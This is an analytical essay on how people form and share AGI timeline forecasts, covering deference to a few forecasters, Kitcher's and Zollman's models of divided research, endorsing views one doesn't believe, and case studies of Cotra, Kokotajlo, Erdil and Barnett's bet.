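### Do AI timelines go back to ten people?

In 2022 Clarke suspected that few of the people who reported AI timelines had worked them out for themselves. If so, they were treating one another's views as independent when those views might all come from a few people (Clarke used ten as an illustration). Clarke worried that people would become too sure of their timelines and slow to change them, and would think the question largely settled because they kept hearing the same answer. Groups of people who talk mainly to each other might also converge on the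 same views for no good reason.

Evan Gaensbauer, a commenter under the post, described a similar case. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain threshold, though he no longer remembers which one. They said they had heard this from smart people they trusted. When he asked a couple of them for more detail, they said it came from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. The dozen reports perhaps counted as only one piece of evidence, but the prediction was correct, so tracing a view to a single source doesn't show that it is false.

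Clarke then ran a survey to find out whom people deferred to. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reports the answers of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, who each named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most:

- The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else.
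- Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them.
- Giving more points for a first choice than for a second or third changed the order a little, but not the overall picture.

This partly supports the worry. Most of the attention respondents gave to others went to five people, and Clarke grouped three of them, Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky, because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments. But Clarke found more variety than expected, and many respondents said they relied on their own judgement.

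The last result is hard to interpret. Anyone could answer the survey, and people who had worked out their own timelines may have been keener to respond. A commenter, jtm, added that people like to think they have their own view, so the survey may show whom they *claim* to defer to. Clarke also didn't define how much thinking makes a view your own, and he asked only whom people deferred to directly. Someone who named a less famous forecaster may have been relying on Cotra indirectly, and nobody asked Cotra whom she relied on.

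The survey is now four years old, and the names have probably changed, but the pattern may not have. In 2025 Benson-Tilsen wrote in *The problem of graceful deference* that the apparent agreement on AGI within a decade was somewhat overconfident and less of an agreement than it seemed. A year later, many forecasters moved to earlier dates together after reading the same METR report.

### Saying whom you defer to

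Clarke's remedy is for people to say how they arrived at their timelines. Someone might say that she spent half an hour putting her own figures into someone else's model, that she trusts Cotra, or that she has no view and doesn't know whom to trust. Anyone who asks for a timeline should also ask how the person arrived at it.

Benson-Tilsen describes several related habits in *Tools for deferring gracefully*, including passing on your sources. If someone tells you only that a drug causes brain damage, you can't do much with the claim. If they name the study, you may know that its analysis was wrong, and you will notice when the next person who warns you about the drug has read the same study.

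Researchers can also separate their own judgments from those they take from others. Someone who thinks AI alignment is hard might say that all the experts whose writing makes sense to her think so, but that she hasn't tried it herself. Her listener then knows that she has judged only which experts make sense. If other people's opinions have changed her probability, she should also give her earlier one, which is her independent impression.

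Benson-Tilsen calls a third habit "Take me to your leader". In some communities, people expect you to defend a belief in argument or give it up. You can't defend a belief you took from someone else, so you are under pressure to invent reasons for it. He suggests saying instead that you trust Carol on the subject, that she has answered her critics so far, and that anyone who wants to change your mind should debate her. In return, people should expect more of Carol than of her followers, though he admits this may be unfair if she never asked for followers.

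The researcher can also avoid deferring by arguing from a weaker claim that she can defend on her own. She may not be able to show that the chance of AGI by 2031 is 10% rather than 30%. But if her proposed project would be worth funding at either number, she only needs to defend the claim that the chance is no higher than 30%.

These habits take little effort and deal directly with double counting. If nine of the ten colleagues had said "because the leader thinks so", the researcher would have known to use the top row of the table. The habits also help critics. Benson-Tilsen complains that he can't argue with a vague consensus, but he could criticise a named person's stated position. Getting people to adopt the habits is difficult. Gaensbauer found that when he asked people whom they were deferring to, they often didn't answer. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would help if others treated "I'm deferring"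 as a respectable reply, since nobody can investigate every question.

He goes further and says the people who followed Yudkowsky into technical research could have avoided their shared mistake without deferring any less, just by saying that they were deferring. That seems too optimistic. Admitting deference stops listeners from counting one opinion many times, and may prompt some of them to question it. But if people keep planning around the leader's date and he is wrong, their projects will still fail together.

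### Rejecting outsiders by reflex

A group that defers too readily to its own leaders may also be too quick to dismiss everyone else. Geoffrey Miller, commenting under Clarke's post, calls this anti-deference. His examples are Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods can lead to AGI, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical about the dangers of AI. Miller suggests that if nobody in AI safety takes Marcus seriously, people may respond to his doubts by becoming *more* confident that AGI is close.

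That response is nearly always a mistake. If Marcus would have been sceptical whatever the evidence, his scepticism has a likelihood ratio of 1, and people should ignore it. It would be evidence that AGI is near only if he were more likely to doubt AGI when it is near than when it is far away. Few people could give a reason to believe that about any critic.

Miller adds that a group can ignore whole fields without deciding to, because none of its members know anyone who works in them. This does the most harm in a community with few independent sources. The people it overlooks are the least likely to have got their opinions from its leaders, so even a fairly unreliable outsider may add more evidence than another well-informed insider.

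### Why a group gains from unpopular views

Some people have to work on ideas that most of the group thinks are wrong, because labelling opinions correctly doesn't produce new evidence. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community often does best if its members split between rival approaches, even when they all agree about which is the most promising. He called this the division of cognitive labour.

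Imagine ten researchers trying to solve a problem. They all think there is a 60% chance that the first of two methods is right and a 40% chance that the second is. Each researcher using the right method has a 30% chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. If all ten choose the first method, the chance that someone succeeds is 58%. If four of them switch to the second, it rises to 83%.

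Kitcher argued that ambition can help the group. If all ten researchers use the first method, each has about a 6% chance of getting the credit, while the first to switch to the second would have a 12% chance. If each researcher chooses the method that gives them the best chance of credit, seven end up on the first method and three on the second. The group then has an 81% chance of success, which is close to the best possible.

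But none of the ten has an unusual belief. A community can prepare both for AGI by 2031 and for a much later date while everyone in it agrees on the probability of each. Clarke similarly writes in a footnote that people should do serious work based on different assumptions about timelines. So the need for varied work, like xccf's worry about career choices, is no reason for the researcher to stay at 10%.

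Differences in belief matter more when people collect evidence only about the options they favour. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied this with computer models from 2007 onwards. In these models, each scientist uses whichever of two treatments currently looks better, observes the results, and shares them with the scientists she is connected to. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to settle on the better treatment.

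A new drug that cures 60% of patients will, by bad luck, cure four or fewer of the first ten about one time in six. If every doctor hears about those ten patients at once, they may all go back to an older drug that cures 50%, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct them. Doctors who haven't heard will keep using the new drug and may find out that it works. Even if everyone hears, a few stubborn doctors may also keep using it long enough to find out, although a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may take far too long to agree.

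In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that his result held only for a small range of them, so it is not a reason for researchers to talk to each other less in general. Fewer connections helped when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, they ran small trials, and the two treatments were nearly equally good. On easier problems, sharing everything was faster and about as reliable.

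Zollman's model fits some questions about AI better than others. If everyone abandoned a safety technique after a few disappointing experiments, researchers might never learn that it works. Evidence about timelines keeps arriving whatever forecasters believe, because companies train new models and publish the results. But researchers still choose what to measure, and if everyone accepted the leader's 80%, few would spend a year measuring the obstacles that might delay AGI.

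### Working from a view you don't believe

A researcher can do that work without being convinced that the leader is wrong. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher imagines an entomologist, Ellie, who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think its colours warn predators that it is poisonous. A new theory is that the moths use their colours to signal to each other. Ellie thinks the usual theory is more likely, but hardly anyone is working on the new one, so she takes it up. She defends it in print and in discussion, and sometimes asserts that it is true, but outside work she admits she doesn't believe it.

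Fleisher thinks Ellie is behaving rationally, and calls her attitude endorsement. Someone who endorses a theory is ready to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, uses it as a premise in her work, and plans her research around it. She does this only within her field, and with the aim of helping the whole field learn more. It is irrational to believe something you think is probably false, but you can rationally endorse it as long as you don't *know* it's false. You can also keep endorsing it despite evidence that would oblige you to give up a belief, because such evidence sometimes turns out to be misleading.

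In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett starts from a dilemma. If disagreement among experts means that philosophers shouldn't believe their own controversial views, then they are irrational if they believe them and insincere if they don't. He suggests that they should reach their views by "insulated" reasoning, which sets aside worries such as the fact that others disagree. They can then hold the resulting views sincerely without believing them outright. A view held this way is very close to an independent impression.

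For example, the leader might persuade the researcher to raise her probability from 10% to 45%, even though her own model still gives 10%. She could still develop and defend that model, as Gregory Lewis recommends, and choose experiments that would test it.

But she can't report a probability as her own just because she endorses the view behind it. Fleisher's *Endorsement and assertion* (2019) distinguishes assertions that advocate a theory from assertions that add to the evidence everyone in the field can use. An abstract in Daily Nous' *Publishing Philosophy One Doesn't Believe* applies this distinction to publishing, and argues that researchers may publish the first kind of claim without believing it but not the second. The researcher may therefore argue in a debate that AGI by 2031 is unlikely, but if someone is collecting forecasts, she should say that her model gives 10% and that her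 all-things-considered view is 45%.

The main objection is that commitment needs belief. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher accepts that people who rationally defend a claim usually believe it. It also seems doubtful that anyone could stick with a theory through years of setbacks while thinking it probably false. Fleisher replies that endorsement can be more resilient than belief and better suited to people who want to be both brave and humble. That may be true of what is rational, but whether people can work this way is a question for psychologists. Emrik gives some reason for doubt in a comment under Clarke's post, where he says his independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates tend to blend together over time. A researcher who only endorses a view may therefore eventually come to believe it.

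A related objection is that Ellie is insincere when she asserts a theory she doesn't believe. Fleisher answers that she isn't deceiving anyone. This is a good answer when she is talking to other entomologists, who know that researchers often argue for theories they are still testing. It is much less convincing when listeners don't know this. If the researcher tells a government minister that AGI by 2031 is unlikely, he will assume she believes this and may put off preparing for AGI, so she should give him her actual estimate of 45%.

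## What must a dissenter about AGI timelines be able to show?

A researcher can defend a model that gives 10% while believing 45%. But if she says that 10% is her all-things-considered view, she has to explain why the leader's opinion didn't move her further. If she takes his 80% as her baseline, she needs 36-to-1 evidence that he hasn't counted to get down to 10%, and hardly anyone has that. A dissenter can more realistically show that the leader's number was a poor baseline.

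### How strong must the evidence be?

If AGI is coming by the end of 2031, she should have at most a 1 in 36 chance (under 3%) of finding evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36. A disappointing training run is much less surprising than that. Suppose she thinks such a setback is three times as likely if AGI isn't coming by then as if it is. Three independent setbacks would lower the leader's 80% only to 13%, so she would need a fourth.

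She needs less evidence if she doesn't start from 80%. If she allows for overconfidence by taking the square root of his odds, for example, she starts from 67% and needs evidence of 18 to 1:

| Baseline | Probability | Evidence needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's number | 80% | 36 to 1 |
| The leader's number, using the square root of his odds | 67% | 18 to 1 |
| The average of his number and her impression | 45% | 7.4 to 1 |
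| Her impression, after counting his opinion as evidence of 3 to 1 | 25% | 3 to 1 |

In the last two rows, she can't use the evidence behind her original 10% again, because both baselines already include it.

The leader shouldn't rule out that such evidence exists. His possible later credences must average 80%, but he can still give up to a 22% chance to learning something that lowers his credence to 10%.

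Forecasters have disagreed by almost this much in public. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Habryka, Cotra and colleagues discussed when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. If each had assumed that the chance of reaching this point was the same every year, Kokotajlo would have given a 75% probability of reaching it by the end of 2031, Cotra 35% and Erdil 13%. Kokotajlo's odds would have been 20 times Erdil's, although all three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

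### Five tests for a dissenter

The researcher should be able to state the leader's case well enough that he accepts it as his own. Otherwise, when she says his reasons are bad, she may just have misunderstood them. He could refuse to accept any summary that makes his view look weak, so it may be fairer to have someone else who shares his view judge the summary. A harder test is to derive his forecast from his assumptions. Erdil could do this for Cotra. He said he would give roughly her forecast if he fully accepted her kind of model. Kokotajlo, by contrast, admitted at the start of the discussion that he didn't understand Erdil's views very well, so he couldn't yet say where they went wrong.

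She should also be able to name the premise they disagree about, so they both know what evidence to look for. This can make her position look harder to defend. Suppose they agree that AGI by 2031 has a 90% chance if AI can automate its own research by 2029, and a 5% chance if it can't. To be consistent with their AGI forecasts, the leader must put the chance that it can at 88%, and she must put it at only 6%. Their odds on that premise differ by a factor of 120, so she must disagree with him even more strongly about the premise than about AGI.

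If the dissenter and the leader disagree about several premises, each difference can be smaller. Suppose AGI by 2031 requires three independent events. The leader reaches 80% if he gives each a 93% chance, and the dissenter reaches 10% if she gives each 46%. But multiplying many doubts easily produces a low number, and the result is too low if developers can get round an obstacle or if success at one step makes the others more likely. People may also be unable to find the premises that explain their disagreement. After three hours of discussion, Habryka and colleagues thought the differences they had identified probably explained some, but not most, of the gap between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's timelines.

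A dissenter can meet the burden most directly by offering evidence or a method that the leader lacks. For example, a commenter under Clarke's post suggested testing Cotra's model by using it to predict when AI would match animal vision or human language. He argued that the model would have predicted a need for far more computing power than developers actually used. Testing a forecaster's method on the past doesn't require secret information. Demanding new evidence from every dissenter would be too strict, though, because someone may notice that the leader has relied too heavily on one weak source.

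The researcher should be able to explain the leader's mistake without flattering herself. If she says he is paid to be optimistic, or that his colleagues all copy one another, she implies that she alone is honest. A better explanation is one that others can check, such as that he took his rate of progress from one paper about an easy task. Money does sometimes bias people, and she can know that a conclusion is wrong before she finds the error. But if she can't explain the mistake, she should take more seriously the possibility that it is hers.

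Finally, she should make a prediction or accept a bet that could go against her. In 2023 all three forecasters said they would move their dates much earlier if AI became far better at transferring what it learns, for example from one kind of video game to another.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is a good example of how to dissent. It makes Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 precise enough to check, describes what progress would have to look like for the forecast to come true, and gives it about a 6% chance. If Anthropic gave the forecast a 50% chance, its odds were about 16 times the author's.

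### Kokotajlo and the biological anchors report

In a 2020 report, Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system and when developers could afford it. She based the first estimate on "biological anchors", comparisons with nature such as the computing power of a human brain. The largest anchor was the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, about 10^45 operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI at the time, had taken about 10^23. For the second estimate, she projected spending, the price of computing, and algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with less computing power. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), her median estimate for transformative AI was 2050.

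Kokotajlo accepted most of Cotra's method. In 2020 he had compared about half a dozen approaches, including polls of AI scientists and trends in world economic output, and thought hers was the best starting point. But he expected training to need a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less computing power than she did. He trusted the comparison with the brain less, and thought developers could train systems mostly on short tasks and add only a little training on long ones. So he did well on the first two tests, understanding the argument and naming a disputed premise, though he had no secret evidence.

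Cotra moved towards Kokotajlo's view. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median around 2040, partly because she thought training on short tasks might be enough. In the 2023 discussion, she counted Kokotajlo among a small group whose views in 2020 had been more correct than hers about how people would build such systems and how quickly they would improve. But she had also expected better products by 2023 than companies had released. Kokotajlo admitted that he had been wrong to assume at least one laboratory would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI.

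In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who had since moved to METR, revised her January forecast. She had expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI systems would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. She raised her forecast to more than 100 hours and kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. She thought full automation was much more likely over the next three to five years, but no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out sooner.

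Cotra's forecasts kept moving in the same direction. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier at the next revision should move it part of the way now. Similarly, if the researcher expects the leader to keep persuading her little by little, she should move part of the way towards the leader's view now.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) finds that Cotra's original report came close on spending and the price of computing but underestimated algorithmic progress. Her main source implied that efficiency on an image-recognition task had improved by about 68% a year. She assumed about 30% because she expected slower progress towards transformative AI, but the actual rate was closer to 200%. Much of the possible improvement on the image task had already been made, while frontier developers still had plenty of room to improve. When John Crox put measured growth rates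 into a later version of the model, the predicted date was 2030.

In 2023 Kokotajlo emphasised how much computing power training would need, rather than how fast effective computing power would grow. On Cotra's assumptions, it would grow 3.6 times a year with all improvements combined, and would take about 22 years to increase a trillionfold. If training needed a thousand times less, as Kokotajlo might have said, the required increase would take about 16 years. If Cotra's requirement was right but growth was 10.7 times a year, as later measurements suggest, it would take about 12. According to Astral Codex Ten, the average of her anchors was probably reasonable. So Kokotajlo may have been closer on the date partly because Cotra's growth rate was too low, which made her date too late, as he thought her training requirement did.

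Being closer to the truth doesn't by itself show that a dissenter's belief was justified, because among many dissenters with different dates, someone will be close by luck. AGI also hasn't arrived, so for now "closer" mostly means closer to what forecasters believe today. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which looks impressive now. But Hans Moravec, who also looked at computing power, predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040.

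The best reason to think Kokotajlo's dissent was justified is that he started from the strongest opposing model, said which input he disputed, and corrected his own mistakes. In 2021 he published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, and he later conceded to a critic that society would change more slowly than he had described. He has kept revising his dates in both directions, and in April 2026 he and his colleagues put his median for an Automated Coder at mid-2028.

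The blogger Nostalgebraist found the weak point in Cotra's model more directly. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on one paper, and she had openly said that she had spent the least time on that part of the model. The researcher could likewise ask the leader which part of his forecast he has thought about least.

### Late-side dissenters

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, half his 2023 estimate. His main evidence is revenue. He estimates that jobs people can do remotely pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that much revenue in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing exponentially, but Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. They doubled their revenue every year in the 1990s and have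 doubled it at most twice since, after inflation.

He also doubts that AI could speed up its own development very much by writing better software. Researchers need real-world data and computing power for experiments, and more AI workers wouldn't supply either. His other argument is that AI becomes slower and more expensive as its tasks become longer and more practical. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but less than ten times faster at tasks such as writing a research report. He therefore expects AI to initially need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces.

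Erdil states his premises clearly and forecasts from revenue trends, a method other forecasters had neglected. He also says that his arguments against a software-driven speed-up aren't very strong, and gives a tenfold speed-up of this kind about a 10% chance within the decade. But his predictions have had mixed results. In 2023 he imagined that AI companies might each earn around $30 billion a year after ten years, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI was already earning about $20 billion. In 2025 he expected no substantial acceleration of AI progress until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's later estimate of a doubling at Anthropic counts against this, although it is far from a tenfold acceleration.

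Erdil seems to have changed his forecast again. If the chance is the same each year, his 2025 median implies about a 12% chance that remote work will be fully automated by the end of 2028. In the 2026 conversation with Kokotajlo, he gave about a 20% chance to a more extreme outcome, AI that surpasses every human expert by then. Even his 2025 figures imply about a 21% chance of full automation of remote work by the end of 2031, so the researcher can't simply cite him to support her 10%.

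The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a different kind of late-side view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because once a model can do something, companies still have to build reliable products and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs.

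This premise is clear, and anyone can test it by watching how quickly people adopt AI. But it mostly concerns what happens *after* AI acquires an ability. The running example defines AGI by what a system can do, so the researcher could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption and still give AGI by 2031 an 80% chance. To use their essay as evidence for a 10% chance, she would have to argue that AI can't acquire the missing abilities without years of use in real workplaces.

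### Barnett's bet

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded to a post that gave more than a 30% chance to extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Their reply, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones. These included high scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. They bet that no more than one would happen by a deadline. One person took the bet for January 2026, with each side staking $500. Another took it for January 2030, staking $1,500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500.

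The odds of the 2030 bet matter more than the fact that Barnett and Besiroglu made it. They needed only a 25% chance of winning to make it worthwhile, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose. Their opponent had to be more than 75% confident of winning, so someone who agreed with the original post's 30% could reasonably have refused to bet against them.

A few months later an AI system did much better than expected on MATH, the mathematics test. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of how hard the problems were. When he downloaded them for the first time, he found that many were routine exercises. In March 2023 he conceded both bets, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu did the same in December. Barnett wrote that he was shocked by how badly he had reasoned about almost every milestone, though he still thought he and Besiroglu had been right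 about the robot.

Some readers thought Barnett should now accept that AGI was only a few years away. He replied that it depended on what they meant by AGI. Over two years, his median for AI that scores very highly in college exams had moved from 2030 to 2025, but his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022) explains part of that change. He had found that language models could reason better than he had thought, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. He had also seen almost everyone else move to earlier dates, and he counted this as evidence even after allowing for people copying one another.

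Barnett did what a dissenter should do when a prediction fails, but the bet was a poor test of his main disagreement with his opponents. He had always thought there was a large gap between good test scores and a transformed economy, and they doubted that the gap was so large.

Refusing to bet isn't good evidence of insincerity either. Money may be worth little after AGI, so people have suggested that the person who expects it later should pay the other now and get a larger sum back if it hasn't arrived. For example, the researcher might expect AGI later than the leader and pay him $100 today. She will want more than $128 back after five years if she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and he won't promise more than that if he can borrow at the same rate. As long as neither expects money to matter after AGI, they can't agree on a repayment, however far apart their probabilities are. A dated public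 prediction avoids this problem.

### Would broad timelines be better?

The researcher could spread her probability over many possible dates instead of choosing a side, as Ord recommends in *Broad Timelines*. He argues that a narrow range would require her to think her peers rarely see the question more clearly than she does, although between equals that happens half the time.

He also points out that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. He cites a forecast by Kokotajlo, one of the best-known proponents of short timelines, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance of this during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The first two add up to 63% by January 2033, so the leader's 80% by the end of 2031 is more confident than Kokotajlo's forecast.

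The history of Cotra's report supports Ord. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, complained that the report used single values for important inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. A range of values would have given more weight to early dates. As written, the report gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as soon as the median forecaster now expects.

Advice to be uncertain doesn't determine what probability to give AGI by 2031. As Erdil pointed out in 2023, you have to choose a typical timescale before you can spread your probability widely. Someone who spreads it evenly over the next 100 years gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the next five. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive during each doubling of the wait, from 1 year up to 100, gives it 35%. Both are very uncertain, but the odds they give differ by a factor of about 10.

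A broad distribution can also be a dissenting view. The researcher's 10% leaves 90% for later dates, which she may have spread over a century. If she widens her forecast *because* experts disagree, she has to give some weight to the leader's distribution, not just stretch her own. Giving the two distributions equal weight would raise her 10% to 45%.

Uncertainty about AGI timelines isn't a reason to relax. Ord compares a minister who picks the timeline he prefers to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Astral Codex Ten similarly complains that many of Cotra's critics argued that her model might be wrong and concluded that there was nothing to worry about. The model's largest error had in fact made AGI look too far away.

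### When acting needs a higher standard

The post that provoked Barnett's bet called on leaders of the effective altruism community to sound an alarm. Its author later retracted it. Sounding an alarm can be worthwhile even if the chance of AGI before 2030 is 30%, and a bet against it at even odds can't show otherwise. As one critic of the bet noted, thinking that AGI won't arrive before 2030 is very different from thinking that nobody should prepare for it.

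Suppose that being unprepared for AGI would cost a country five times as much as preparing, so that it should prepare if the chance of AGI is above 20%. By the researcher's own estimate of 10%, it should wait. But if she thinks there is a 15% chance that the leader's number is the right one to use, she should base her advice on 20.5% and recommend preparing. Because a modest doubt about her own judgement can reverse her advice, she has reason to act on her all-things-considered view. The standard is higher only in that she can't leave out anyone's opinion.

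A stricter standard makes sense when a dissenter's mistake would harm other people and they couldn't undo it. She can spend a year of her own time on the assumption that AGI is far away, but the stricter standard applies to dropping a safety measure at a laboratory for the same reason, especially if others could make the same decision. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a safeguard is unnecessary, there is a 65% chance that at least one will drop it. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. The laboratory that acts is likely to be the one that made the largest error, so a dissenter should want others to check her reasons before she acts.

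Dissenters who expect AGI early can also harm others. Ord worries that many people heard the date in *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, and will dismiss everyone who warns about AI if 2027 passes uneventfully. Kokotajlo can reasonably believe that AGI may come that soon. But a government would need to be confident that AGI won't come late before it closed its long-term research programmes because of his forecast. His own distribution gives almost a one in four chance that AGI will take more than three presidential terms.
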